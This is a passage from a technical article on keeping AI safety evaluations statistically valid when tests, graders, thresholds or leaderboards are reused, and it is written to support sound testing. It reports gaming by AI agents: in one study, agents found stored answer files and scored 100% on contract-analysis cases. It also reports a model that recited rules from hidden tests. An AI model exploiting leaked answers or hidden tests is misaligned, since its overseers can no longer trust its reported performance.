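The main rival to CELEUS, Cer-Eval, groups similar items and adjusts the groups as results come in, but its proof assumes that the groups are fixed. In a simulation with a nominal error rate of 5%, Cer-Eval's interval at the stopping point missed the true value 16.1% of the time, compared with 2.1% for CELEUS. On three real benchmarks with 68,221 to 127,600 items, CELEUS reached an interval five percentage points wide after grading a median of 3,156 to 5,840 items, depending on the benchmark. A standard betting method needed more items, and CELEUS reduced the number by 54 to 62%.

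The savings are useful for measuring general ability but not for testing against the developer's 1% threshold, because an interval five points wide can't separate a failure rate of 0.5% from one of 2%. CELEUS also uses Hoeffding's inequality to widen its interval, to allow for the difference between the pool and the population. Even for the pool of 68,221 items, this adds 0.57 percentage points on each side, more than half the threshold. A developer with fresh, independent requests can avoid this widening by betting directly on the population's failure rate.

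### Tuning cut-offs batch by batch

A developer can also collect calibration data in batches and stop when the cut-off is good enough. Marchant and colleagues do this for databases that filter records by a question in plain language, such as whether a summary is accurate. A model that is cheap to run scores every record. The system accepts records above an upper cut-off, rejects those below a lower one, and sends the rest to a model that costs more to run. Users set targets for precision, the share of accepted records that match, and recall, the share of matching records that the system accepts.

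ACTIS labels a batch of records with the expensive model and tests which cut-offs meet both targets. It then estimates whether labeling another batch would save more than it costs. It tests the cut-offs in a fixed order, starting with the safest, as Learn then Test does. It uses anytime-valid tests because the decision to continue depends on the labels collected so far.

The researchers also audited existing methods on 42 benchmarks, with a 95% accuracy target and a 5% error limit. LOTUS broke its stated guarantee on 90.5% of the benchmarks, and ScaleDoc on 64.3%. In the worst cases, they fell short of the target by more than 76 and 86 percentage points, respectively. The researchers attribute these failures to uncorrected testing of many cut-offs and to approximations that break down when one class is rare. Peeking doesn't explain them, since both systems draw a single sample of a fixed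 size. ACTIS and a rival system, BARGAIN, had no detectable violations, and ACTIS needed up to 5.1 times fewer calls to the expensive model.

By default, however, ACTIS uses a faster test instead of a betting test. The faster test's guarantee holds only as the sample grows, and an early run of successes can lead to a premature conclusion because a sample with no failures shows no variation. The researchers add three safeguards, including an exact binomial check, and these worked in their experiments. They also offer a betting version with a finite-sample guarantee, which is the better choice for a safety cut-off where failures are rare.

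### Changing the model during the test

Anytime-valid methods let a developer check results repeatedly as new items come in, but not redesign the model in response and retest it on the same items. An engineer who patches only the failed requests and reruns the betting test on them all will see no failures, so the capital reaches 20 after 373 requests even if the true failure rate is still 1%. Ville's inequality no longer applies, because the engineer already knew how the bets would turn out. *CELEUS* also requires the model to be frozen before anyone draws the pool.

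Fresh requests solve this problem, but the developer still can't carry the capital over from one version to the next. If the capital reaches 20 after several changes to the model, the test shows only that at least one version had a failure rate below 1%. Most of the capital may have come from an earlier version, and the latest may be worse.

The developer should instead start each version at 1 and raise the value it must reach each time. If the first version has to reach 40 and the requirement doubles for each later version, the error limits are 2.5%, 1.25%, 0.625% and so on, and they never add up to more than 5%. With bets on a failure rate of 0.2%, the first version needs 459 clean requests, and each later version needs about 86 more than the one before. The engineer can study every earlier failure in detail, provided that the next version is tested on requests nobody has used. Testing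 new versions on old requests requires e-values combined with a correction for reuse.

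## Test items, graders and thresholds shaped by earlier results

A developer can freeze the model, use requests that nobody has run, and still lose the 5% guarantee if earlier results influenced the choice of requests, the grader's instructions, the metric or the threshold. If people make any of these choices after seeing how models perform, the test may no longer measure the failure rate in the population, or the standard may depend partly on the result it is used to judge.

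### Keeping or dropping items

Benchmark builders often discard questions that are easy for current models. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, excludes any question that a leading model answered correctly when the exam was being built (University of Sydney, 2026). MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the general-knowledge test MMLU, leaves out questions that more than four of eight models answered correctly.

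Such filters break the assumption that the items come from the population of interest. Suppose the developer in the running example drops every request that all current models refuse. If these make up 90% of requests and the new model refuses them too, a true failure rate of 0.5% becomes 5% on the remaining requests, and the model will almost certainly fail the gate.

The opposite filter produces false passes. Reviewers might remove requests that most models fail because they assume the wording is ambiguous. If this removes three-quarters of the requests that a model with a 2% failure rate would fail, the model's chance of passing the 299-request test rises from 0.24% to 22%.

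A filter is also unfair to the models used to build it. Suppose exactly four of the other seven models on the MMLU-Pro panel get a question right. The builders drop the question if the eighth model also gets it right and keep it if the eighth model gets it wrong. The eighth model's answer affects only questions like this, so every question kept because of its answer is one it got wrong. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) shows that a model's own answers in the filtering step can therefore never raise its score on the filtered set, provided that the same answers are used for scoring.

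Li measured the penalty by giving panel seats to outside models instead. On the coding benchmark BigCodeBench, a panel member lost 4.07 percentage points when the panel had eight models and 0.39 when it had 96. Members of eight-model panels still lost 1.24 points when Li scored their answers to a prompt format not used in the vote. When half of the panel came from one model family, models in that family that had not voted also lost about 0.66 points.

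The effect on rankings can be larger. Four of the eight models used to filter questions for MMLU-Pro were from the Llama 2 family. Li found 36 pairs of models whose order clearly reversed on the MMLU questions that MMLU-Pro kept, and in every pair the model that dropped below the other was derived from Llama 2. A later review also removed some questions, so the filter may not explain all of these reversals. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) had reported a similar pattern for filters that use a single model. No model's rank improved when the filter model shared its pretrained base.

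Filtering for difficulty also raises the share of questions with errors in the answer key, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong, which makes the question look hard. Suppose 5 of 100 draft questions have wrong answers in the key, and current models solve 80% of the other 95 but never match the wrong answers. The filter removes 76 sound questions and none of the faulty ones, so 5 of the remaining 24, or 21%, are faulty.

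FutureHouse, a company that builds research agents, found that about 29% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam conflicted with published research. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong* (bohaska, 2025) reports that the company blamed the incentive used to build the benchmark. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* notes that reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question. Scale AI, one of the exam's makers, later estimated expert disagreement at about 18% on a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions.

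New test items don't help if they pass through the same filter. Reweighting doesn't help either, because the dropped items had no chance of appearing in the test. The developer needs new requests drawn from the whole population, but can keep the filtered ones for development, where hard cases are useful.

### Rewriting the grader's instructions

When a language model grades the test answers, engineers often read its grades and rewrite its grading instructions to fix mistakes. The scoring rule then depends on those answers, so the guarantee no longer applies.

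Corrections to a grader tend to make a model look safer, even when every correction is right, because engineers usually check the answers the grader marked as failures. Suppose the grader misses 20% of real failures and wrongly flags 0.2% of safe answers. If a model's true failure rate is at the 1% threshold, the two errors cancel out and the reported rate is 1.0%. An engineer then reads the reported failures and rewrites the grader's instructions to prevent the false alarms, but doesn't see the missed failures because the grader recorded them as passes. The reported rate falls to 0.8%, which nearly doubles the risk of a false pass.

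An engineer can also overfit a grader's instructions to the labelled answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a grader of code quality tuned on 15 software directories until it agreed with human scores 80% of the time. With the same instructions, it agreed with the reference scores on 51.9% of the full set of 54 directories. That set includes the original 15, so agreement on the other 39 was only about 41%. Overfitting may not explain the whole gap, because the reference scores for those 39 came from a model calibrated to the human scores.

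Automated rewriting can even break a grader while lowering its measured error. In an early version of Wahi's system, an optimizer replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The software could no longer read the grader's output, so it silently gave every answer a default score of 3 out of 5. That was closer to the human average than the original scores were, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the change.

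A tester who tries several graders and chooses one after seeing the results has even more freedom to push those results in either direction. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 text-labelling tasks from published social science studies, using 18 language models and several versions of the prompts. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant result. For 98.1% of those with a true effect, at least one combination hid it.

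The correction for grader error in *Noisy but Valid* also depends on using the right data. It converts a threshold α for the true failure rate into a threshold for the rate that the grader reports:

α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α

TPR is the share of real failures that the grader catches, and FPR is the share of safe answers that it flags. Suppose a developer measures a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1%. For a 1% limit on the true failure rate, the cutoff for the reported rate, α′, is 1.79%. An engineer then rewrites the grader's instructions, which reduces the FPR to 0.2%, but the developer keeps using the old FPR estimate. A model with a true failure rate of 2% now has a reported rate of about 1.8%, so the effective limit is about 2% instead of the intended 1%.

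*Noisy but Valid* therefore requires choosing the grader and estimating its errors on separate data, or correcting for the number of graders tried. It also warns that its normal approximation may be imprecise when failures are rare, as they are in the running example.

A lenient grader will be just as lenient with new requests, so the developer also needs new human labels, collected after freezing the grader's instructions. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that changes that fix known failures can break cases the grader previously handled well, so the developer needs to check more than the mistakes that prompted rewriting the instructions. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) followed good practice by tuning a grader on 540 labelled answers and holding out another 108 to check it.

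Tuning doesn't always overfit. *Who Drifted* (2026) fitted simple corrections to a cheap grader's scores on 600 items, and needed another 600 to find out that the corrections left almost no bias on new items.

### Choosing the metric or subgroup afterwards

The guarantee also holds only if the developer chose in advance which quantity to test. Suppose a test has 300 requests in each of five categories of malicious software, and the model's true failure rate is 1% in each. The chance that at least one category has no failures is 22%. A developer who reports only that category makes the model look safer than it is.

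If the developer fixed the five categories beforehand, the union bound applies, and a category needs 459 clean requests to pass. If the developer invents a category after reading the failures, there is no fixed list of categories to correct for.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) shows how selecting the items that human raters dispute most can make language models seem to outperform human raters. The researchers selected code summaries on which raters disagreed and compared GPT-4-turbo with a held-out human rater. The held-out rater showed the same apparent advantage, so it came from the way the researchers had selected and pooled the ratings.

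The choice of metric can change the ranking of models just as much. Li compared models that predict missing links in a database of word meanings, using two metrics. AUC is the chance that a model ranks the right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Mean reciprocal rank mainly rewards putting the right answer first. The two metrics ranked 6 of 15 pairs of models in opposite orders. TransE had the highest AUC and the lowest mean reciprocal rank of any trained model, so someone who chose the metric after seeing the results could have called it either the best or the worst.

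Choosing a metric or subgroup after seeing the results biases the evaluation towards the result the person choosing wants. New test items correct this if the developer chooses the metric and subgroup before running them.

### Moving the threshold

Suppose the model fails once in 299 requests, which gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 1.6% on its failure rate. The developer then raises the threshold from 1% to 2% and releases the model. The claim that the failure rate is below 2% is still valid at 95% confidence, because the bound falls below the true rate at most 5% of the time, whatever threshold it is later compared with.

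The developer has lost the protection of the original threshold. A developer who always moves the threshold to just above the bound will release every model. Testing on new requests won't fix this, because the statistics were already valid. The developer has to justify the new threshold on grounds that don't depend on the result.

Changing the confidence level after seeing a model's results can raise the gate's false-pass rate. If a developer accepts 90% confidence whenever a model fails at 95%, that rate can reach 10%.

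### The AusClinBench case

*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tests whether models know Australian clinical rules, such as when the government subsidises a medicine. Epstein ran it on 28 models between July and October 2026. A plan written before the first run specified how to compare the leading model's accuracy with a 90% threshold. The verdict would be that models fail if the leading model's whole 95% interval was below the threshold, and that they pass if it was all above. If the interval crossed the threshold, the test would need more questions.

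On 7 September, after seeing results for 25 models, Epstein raised the threshold to 95%. The stated reason was that a one-in-ten error rate is too high for rules that decide a subsidy, a bill or a vaccine.

GPT-6 Astra Pro has the highest score in the October release, with 127 of 137 correct (92.7%, interval 87.1% to 96.0%). The table uses the same interval formula to show what each threshold would require.

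| Threshold | Models fail | Undecided | Models pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (original) | 116 or fewer correct | 117 to 130 | 131 or more |
| 95% (revised) | 125 or fewer correct | 126 to 135 | 136 or 137 |

The verdict is undecided under both thresholds, so the change did not determine it. But the leader would fail with two fewer correct answers under the revised threshold, compared with eleven fewer under the original.

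A margin of two answers is small for a test whose answer key comes from one doctor and has had no independent review. Epstein had already found one outdated answer in the key, which marked 19 of the 28 models wrong for giving the current rule. Correcting it raised the leader's score from 126 to 127.

The leader's score is also the highest of 28 estimates, so luck has probably inflated it. Epstein acknowledges this and that the rule does not correct for it. A cautious correction that divides the error limit among all 28 models widens the leader's interval to roughly 83% to 97%, which still contains both thresholds. The rule also sets no maximum number of questions, so checking the verdict repeatedly as the test grows would raise the error rate.

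Scoring also changed after results were available. Epstein examined answers marked wrong and found that exact matching had rejected some correct ones because of their wording, such as "the entire limb" instead of "entire_limb". Converting nine questions to multiple choice raised every model's score by 0.3 to 4.8 points. Some of the gain may have come from making the questions easier, since a model can recognise a listed answer that it could not produce itself.

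Epstein could conclude that models differ widely, with scores from 51.5% to 92.7%, and that most errors disappear when the model is given the relevant rule. The data could not show whether the highest-scoring model meets either threshold, or how the top five models tested through the standard route rank. If the highest-scoring model kept scoring 92.7%, Epstein would need about 350 questions for its whole interval to fall below 95%.

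The disclosure is unusually complete. Epstein gives the date of the change, the reason for it and the verdict under both thresholds. Epstein also says that the project would have continued after a "models fail" verdict, and that raising the threshold made this verdict easier to reach. New questions could properly test the new 95% threshold if Epstein also named the model and planned the looks at the results in advance.

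### Contamination

Contamination means that test items, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data. The model then depends on the holdout even if the developer never tested it on those items before the final test. The model can memorise answers from exact copies. Paraphrases can teach it the same answers but are harder to find, because a search for the original wording misses them.

Suppose a model with a true failure rate of 2% has learned to refuse 80% of the requests in a 299-request holdout because they were in its training data. Only 60 requests can still reveal a failure, so the model's chance of passing with no failures rises from 0.24% to 30%. In a test of dangerous capabilities, memorised solutions make the model look more capable, so the likely error is stopping a deployment unnecessarily.

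A developer might train a model on the test's type of task, for example by writing thousands of requests in the style of the test and training the model to refuse them. The model's low failure rate on new requests in that style would be real, but it would be weak evidence about other styles. Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this "biased overtraining" in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?* and cite a 2023 experiment in which a 13-billion-parameter model matched GPT-4 on benchmarks such as MMLU after fine-tuning aimed at the tests.

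A November 2026 study, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), found direct evidence of copied test items in base models, which have been trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. The researchers tested four public base models on 20 benchmarks:

1. Give the model a few solved examples and one test question.
2. Let it keep writing after it answers.
3. Compare the new text with the other items in the same test set.
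4. Count an item as leaked only if the complete question, any options or context, and the reference answer all match.

Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 96.3% of the coding problems in HumanEval with their reference solutions, 85.4% of the science questions in OpenBookQA and 80.1% of the maths problems in GSM8K. It also reproduced a typo from HumanEval. None of the copied items were in its input.

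The researchers then recalculated each model's average score with every leaked item marked wrong.

| Base model | Original average | Leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last. The adjusted scores are not estimates of true ability, because a model might have solved some leaked items anyway. On OpenBookQA, ERNIE's score fell from 98.6% to 14.2%, yet it correctly answered about 97% of the questions with no detected leak. On the graduate-level science test GPQA, it got about 76% of the leaked questions right and 50% of the others, which is better evidence that memorisation helped. But the two groups may differ in difficulty, and some leaks may have gone undetected.

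The adjustment also counts some matches as wrong even though the researchers do not treat them as evidence of leakage. WinoGrande consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, so a model given one can guess the other. These matches account for about a third of the small score losses for Hy3 and DeepSeek.

### Detecting contamination

Every common detection method can miss contamination, and some can also raise false alarms.

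| Sign of contamination | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The model finds the test text unusually predictable | Predictable text need not be memorised |
| It completes a question from the first half | The first half may give away the rest |
| It scores lower on newly written versions of the test | The new versions may be harder |
| It writes out other test items | Paraphrases and items it doesn't recite go undetected |
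| It reproduces a canary, a unique string placed in the test files | Copies may leave the string out |

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gives an example of false negatives. HumanEval+ uses the same questions as HumanEval, but its reference solutions can differ. Under the strict rule, ERNIE leaked 96.3% of HumanEval but only 6.1% of HumanEval+. If only the question has to match, the figure for HumanEval+ is 98.8%. The researchers warn that finding no matches doesn't show the training data were clean.

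They also tested assistants that had been through further training. Kimi-K3.1-Pro's success rate on 89 familiar coding tasks fell from 83.8% to 68.0% when the requirements or starting code changed. The model could have overfitted to the original tasks, or the new versions could have been harder. Stronger evidence of overfitting came from another benchmark, where the model stated what appeared to be rules from the hidden tests that were not in its instructions. It did this on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with one for its predecessor.

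Comparing scores on public and private items is a weaker check still. Models scored 68.3% on AusClinBench's 30 public questions and 72.0% on its 112 private ones, so the public questions were not easier for them. Epstein points out that this comparison doesn't test for contamination, and that such a test would need a canary or a published hash (a digital fingerprint) of the private questions. The two groups may also differ in difficulty. Three models received the private questions through a service without controls on data collection, so they may not stay private.

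Answers can also leak during a test. Wahi's agents found stored answer files on the computer and scored 100% on 47 contract-analysis cases. The same system scored 68.1% when rerun without access to the files. The agents' perfect score revealed the leak, because one case had a faulty answer that no honest analysis could produce.

New items correct for copies and paraphrases of test items in a model's training data if evaluators write them after that data was collected and keep them private until the test. Liang and colleagues generate tests from newly published research papers every six months, use each test for one round of evaluation, then publish it and mark it as expired. New items of the same type don't correct for training on that type of task, so the developer also needs to test other kinds of requests that users might send.

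## How much overfitting test reuse has caused in practice

In the worst case, reusing a test set quickly makes its scores unreliable. On 50,000 yes-or-no items, a boosting attack with 5,000 random submissions would raise a score by about 7 points without improving the model. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, has a test set of that size. Researchers have published hundreds of results on it and probably ran thousands more tests while tuning. CIFAR-10, a benchmark of much smaller images, has been used similarly for about as long.

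Studies of these and other benchmarks have found far less overfitting from test reuse than the worst case allows. But most of them examined whether reuse changes which of two models scores higher. The findings are less reassuring for a deployment gate, which compares one model's score with a fixed threshold.

### New test sets for old benchmarks

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. They drew new images from the same sources and copied the labelling instructions, collecting 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They then ran a decade's worth of models on the old and new images.

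Every model was less accurate on the new test sets, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the rankings barely changed. The top model on the original ImageNet test set came third on the new one, and AlexNet, a much older network, stayed in 64th place.

The better models tended to lose less accuracy on the new test images. Each extra point of accuracy on the old images went with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images. If the gains of the past decade had come from tuning to the old images, the later models should have lost the most, since their developers had the most earlier results to learn from. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were probably a little harder and that reuse is an unlikely explanation for the drops. They also note that the evidence doesn't rule out reuse having inflated every model's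 score by roughly the same amount, which would leave the ranking intact.

Inflating every model's score by the same amount doesn't change their ranking on a leaderboard, but it can let a model pass a deployment threshold it would otherwise fail. The best ImageNet model scored 82.9% on the old images and 72.2% on the new ones, so it would have passed an 80% accuracy threshold only on the old images. Safety thresholds limit error rates, and the model's error rate was more than half again as high on the new images, at 27.8% compared with 17.1%.

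| Benchmark and model | Error on old images | Error on new images | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 1.6% | 4.5% | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, random features (an older method) | 14.4% | 26.9% | 1.9 |
| ImageNet, best model | 17.1% | 27.8% | 1.6 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 43.5% | 56.0% | 1.3 |

The best CIFAR-10 model lost only 2.9 points of accuracy on the new images, but its error rate nearly tripled. The upper end of the 95% interval for its error rate on the old images was 1.9%, so it would have passed a 2% threshold.

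The better models could have larger ratios without being overfitted. Recht and colleagues describe a simple model in which accuracy depends on the difference between a classifier's skill and an image's difficulty. If every image becomes harder by the same amount, enough to raise the best CIFAR-10 model's error rate from 1.6% to 4.5%, the random-features method's error rate rises from 14.4% to 27.0%, close to the measured 26.9%.

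### Separating a harder sample from reuse

A drop in score on new data can come from chance, reuse of the old items, or a difference between the old and new populations. Chance is easy to rule out here because it accounts for about one point at most with 10,000 images. The other two causes are hard to tell apart afterward.

Small choices about which images to include had a large effect on measured accuracy. The builders of ImageNet had shown candidate images to paid workers and kept those that most workers matched to the label. Recht and colleagues used the same process to make three new ImageNet test sets from one pool of candidates. All three contained correctly labelled images, but they differed in how often workers had matched each image to its label. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on one set, 3.2 points lower on another and 2.1 points higher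 on the third.

The set with the 11.8-point drop was the one meant to match the original. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in the matching. It relied on the judgments of about ten workers per image, and the pool contained many unclear images, so workers picked some images often only by chance. They compare this to flipping each coin in a pile of fair coins ten times and keeping the ones that land heads every time. The kept coins have the same record as two-headed coins, but about half of their next flips will be tails.

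Engstrom and colleagues then showed each image to 40 new workers. The workers picked the old images 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7%, although the new images had scored slightly higher in the first round of judgments. After correcting for the bias, they could not explain 3.6 points (±1.5) of the 11.7-point drop. Reuse may explain some or none of those 3.6 points, because other differences between the old and new images could also have caused them.

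Test builders can separate the effect of reuse from a difference in difficulty if they plan for it from the start. They collect one large pool of items, split it at random, give developers one half and keep the other private. Years later, they run the same models on both halves. The halves differ in difficulty only by chance, so any larger difference in scores comes from reuse. Recht and colleagues knew of no such private half for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

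When no test items were held in reserve, a comparison group can help explain a drop in scores on new items. If the new items are harder, models not tuned on the old items should drop about as much as similar models that were. If only the tuned models' scores drop, test reuse is the more likely cause.

The locked half has to be large when failures are rare. Suppose the developer in the running example has tuned a model until its measured failure rate is 0.5%, but its true rate is still 1%. The developer needs about 3,679 requests in each half to have an 80% chance of noticing the difference, the same number needed to compare two models with those rates.

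If users' requests resemble the harder sample, the model will do worse on them whatever caused the drop in score, so the release decision is the same. The cause matters for choosing a remedy, because fresh test items correct for reuse but not for a biased way of selecting items.

### The Kaggle competitions

Most Kaggle competitions already have a random split of this kind. Some test items determine the public leaderboard, the private items decide the final ranking, and participants don't know which are which. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues used this split to look for overfitting in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

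"A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning" focuses on 34 Kaggle competitions scored by plain accuracy. In most of them, the average public score was within two percentage points of the average private score, and it was lower about as often as it was higher. Overfitting should be greatest among the submissions with the highest public scores, but even the top tenth of submissions in the four most popular competitions had gaps of only about one percentage point.

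One of the four competitions, on speech recognition, had 24,263 submissions and 3,171 public items. With yes-or-no labels, a boosting attack using that many submissions could raise the accuracy of random guessing on the public items from 50% to about 94%. The top submissions in the competition scored slightly higher on the private items than on the public ones.

Five competitions had larger gaps, which Roelofs and colleagues all attribute to problems other than reuse. One had not split its items at random. Three had a public or private set of about 200 items or fewer. The fifth had about 4,000 items, but they were brain recordings from seven people, so the effective sample was very small. They suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for protection against overfitting, but say a reliable recommendation needs broader study.

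Some overfitting probably occurred. Large gaps were more common than random splitting alone would explain, especially among the top submissions. The test for this assumes that each submission had its own random split, so a group of similar submissions can make the overfitting look worse than it was.

An error of one point matters little in a competition where the best entries get 55% right, as in one of the four. But it equals the developer's entire release threshold of 1%, so a model with a true failure rate of 1.8% would appear to fail 0.8% of the time and would pass. Kaggle's participants also had a reason to distrust small gains in their public scores, because they knew that hidden items would decide the result, whereas a developer who tunes on the same requests that decide the release has no such reason.

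### Why the damage was mild

Part of the explanation is that models resemble each other. All 66 of the ImageNet classifiers that Mania and colleagues studied were right on 27.8% of the images, and all were wrong on another 4.7%, so those images had no effect on how the models ranked. The similarity is even greater within one project. In an automated search for network designs on CIFAR-10, two randomly chosen candidates were both right or both wrong on 97.5% of images on average, compared with about 94% expected if models of the same accuracy made errors independently.

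A large test set already protects against overfitting, and similarity between models only adds to that protection. By the standard union bound, 50,000 images are enough to measure 257,397 classifiers with typical ImageNet accuracy to within one percentage point, provided nobody used the test results to choose the classifiers. That is precise enough to rank image classifiers but far too coarse for a 1% threshold.

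ImageNet also has 1,000 possible labels, which makes it harder to overfit through lucky guesses. A random list of answers to 50,000 yes-or-no questions typically lands about 0.22 percentage points above or below its expected score. With 1,000 labels, the typical deviation is only 0.014 points, so the boosting attack gains much less from each list. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) prove in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that the number of submissions needed for a given amount of overfitting grows at least in proportion to the number of classes.

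An attacker can partly overcome this by starting from a good model. The best attack that Feldman and colleagues found on ImageNet considers only the two labels that an existing model rates most likely for each image. It overfits by about 3 points with 5,000 submissions. They think a well-intentioned developer is unlikely to do something this elaborate by accident.

A refusal test gets little of this protection. Each request has two outcomes, and everyone knows that refusal is the right one, so the developer only has to learn which changes happen to work on the requests in the test. With 300 requests, chance alone typically moves the measured rate of a model at the threshold by about 0.6 percentage points, which is enough for a developer comparing many versions to select one that scored well by luck.

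Blum and Hardt proposed another reason. If researchers react only when a model clearly beats the previous best, most chance fluctuations never influence what they build next. Recht and colleagues considered both this explanation and the limited variety of the models, and found little evidence for preferring either. An engineer preparing for a gate, however, often reads every failed request and changes the model in response.

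### Tuning on the test set deliberately

Machine learning researchers often tune models on the same data they use to report results. ImageNet's official test labels are hidden, so researchers usually report results on its validation images. The official example code for PyTorch, a widely used software library, keeps the checkpoint that scores best on those images. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) measured how much this practice inflates scores.

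They used five benchmarks with eight model designs each. For every design, they repeated the following procedure 30 times:

1. Split the data at random into training, validation and test sets.
2. Train 30 models with randomly chosen settings, such as the learning rate.
3. Pick the model that does best on the validation set and the one that does best on the test set.
4. Compare the two models' scores on the test set.

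Both choices come from the same 30 trained models, so the difference between their scores isolates the effect of using the test set to choose. The study used 36,000 trained models.

| Benchmark | Task | Average gain from tuning on the test set, by design | Change in ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Recognising objects in images | 0.08 to 0.18 points | None |
| MNIST-1D | Recognising digits from simple signals | 0.72 to 1.56 points | None |
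| CoLA | Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 0.20 to 0.85 points | One neighbouring pair |
| MRPC | Recognising paraphrases | 0.99 to 1.58 points | One neighbouring pair |
| RTE | Judging whether one text follows from another | 1.26 to 2.81 points | None |

The gain on CIFAR-10 did not carry over to new images. When the researchers tested the chosen models on the new images from Recht and colleagues, the two selection methods gave scores that differed by no more than chance would explain.

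Fregonara and colleagues conclude that comparisons are reasonable if everyone tunes on the test set, because the scores all rise by similar amounts. Comparing a model tuned on the test set with rivals tuned on validation data is unfair. When they made this comparison for the 40 combinations of design and benchmark, the model tuned on the test set overtook a higher-ranked rival in 18 of them.

Tuning on the test set can change whether a model passes a threshold even when the comparison between models remains fair. On RTE, the language model DistilBERT came last under both methods, averaging 59.1% when tuned on validation data and 61.9% when tuned on the test set. The two methods would usually lead to different decisions under a 60% threshold, even though the ranking didn't change. The researchers also note that in 35 of the 40 combinations, the average gain was smaller than the ordinary variation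 between runs. But that variation can move a score in either direction, while tuning on the test set only raises it, and a confidence bound doesn't account for this bias.

The experiment also involves only a mild form of reuse. Random search picks its 30 settings without using earlier results, so the experiment shows the winner's curse among candidates fixed in advance. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that searches guided by earlier scores, including tuning by hand, could produce larger gaps.

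### Private testing and attacks on leaderboards

Scores can be inflated even when every test uses fresh data. Chatbot Arena keeps collecting new votes, so the advantage from the private testing described in *The Leaderboard Illusion* came from choosing which score to publish, not from reusing a fixed set of questions. If Meta's 27 variants had been equally good and each score had a 95% margin of error of 20 points, the highest score would have been about 20 points too high on average. Some of an actual winner's lead may be genuine, but outsiders who see only one score can't tell how much.

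Selective disclosure would be more serious at a gate, for the same reason that repeating a failed test is. If a developer privately tests 27 models that each fail on exactly 1% of requests, using 299 new requests for each model, there is a 75% chance that at least one passes.

The 2026 attacks by Allouah and Duchi cast doubt on the idea that developers avoid overfitting by reacting only to clear records. Modern benchmarks report results on several tasks, so a model can be the best in many ways, and developers can react to each one.

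The final router in those attacks took a majority vote of random routers, which all chose between the same two models, selected because they made different mistakes. It was often a "false winner" that ranked first on the reused items but not on held-out ones. Averaged over the four benchmarks, this happened in 95.2% of trials when the leaderboard released task-level results and in 48.5% when it released only record totals.

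The difference came largely from how much each leaderboard disclosed. In an average trial on HELM Capabilities, the leaderboard with task-level results released task scores for about 1,018 random routers, while the other released about two record totals. The table shows the damage when task-level results were available.

| Benchmark | Reused items | Submissions | Final router's average rank, reused items | Average rank, held-out items | Leaderboard error in the worst tenth of trials |
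|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 1,064 | 32,768 | 1.3 | 5.7 | at least 6.4 points |
| LiveBench | 204 | 2,048 | 1.2 | 2.6 | at least 10.5 points |
| HELM Lite | 2,721 | 32,768 | 1.0 | 4.1 | at least 4.6 points |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 1,278 | 32,768 | 1.0 | 3.2 | at least 11.9 points |

First place was easier to reach on some benchmarks than others, because the router had to beat 68 real models on HELM Capabilities but only seven on the Open LLM Leaderboard. The errors in the last column matter more for a deployment gate, because they are all several times the size of a 1% threshold.

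Requiring an improvement of at least half a point on HELM Capabilities before releasing anything reduced false winners to 8.4% of trials when only record totals were available, and to 66.8% when task-level results were available. Larger minimums reduced the rate further but can also hide real progress.

Allouah and Duchi acknowledge that ordinary development may not do this kind of damage. Their budgets were 10 to 31 submissions per reused item. The Kaggle speech competition had nearly eight per public item and no comparable damage, so the number of submissions alone is a poor guide to the risk. How the developer uses the scores matters at least as much.

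## Methods that keep a reused test set valid

A developer overfits to a holdout by learning about its particular items. Methods for safe reuse limit how much the released results reveal about those items by adding random noise, releasing fewer results or making them coarser. The guarantee that results on the holdout are statistically valid then holds however the developer uses them, including to design the next model.

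### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues designed Thresholdout for a developer who has full access to a training set but can consult the holdout only through a program. Each question asks for an average between 0 and 1, such as a model's failure rate. The program then works as follows:

1. Compute the average on the training set and on the holdout.
2. Compare the difference between the two with a permitted gap, such as 4 percentage points, plus some random noise.
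3. If the difference is smaller, return the training average.
4. If it is larger, return the holdout average with fresh noise added, and deduct one from a budget.
5. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

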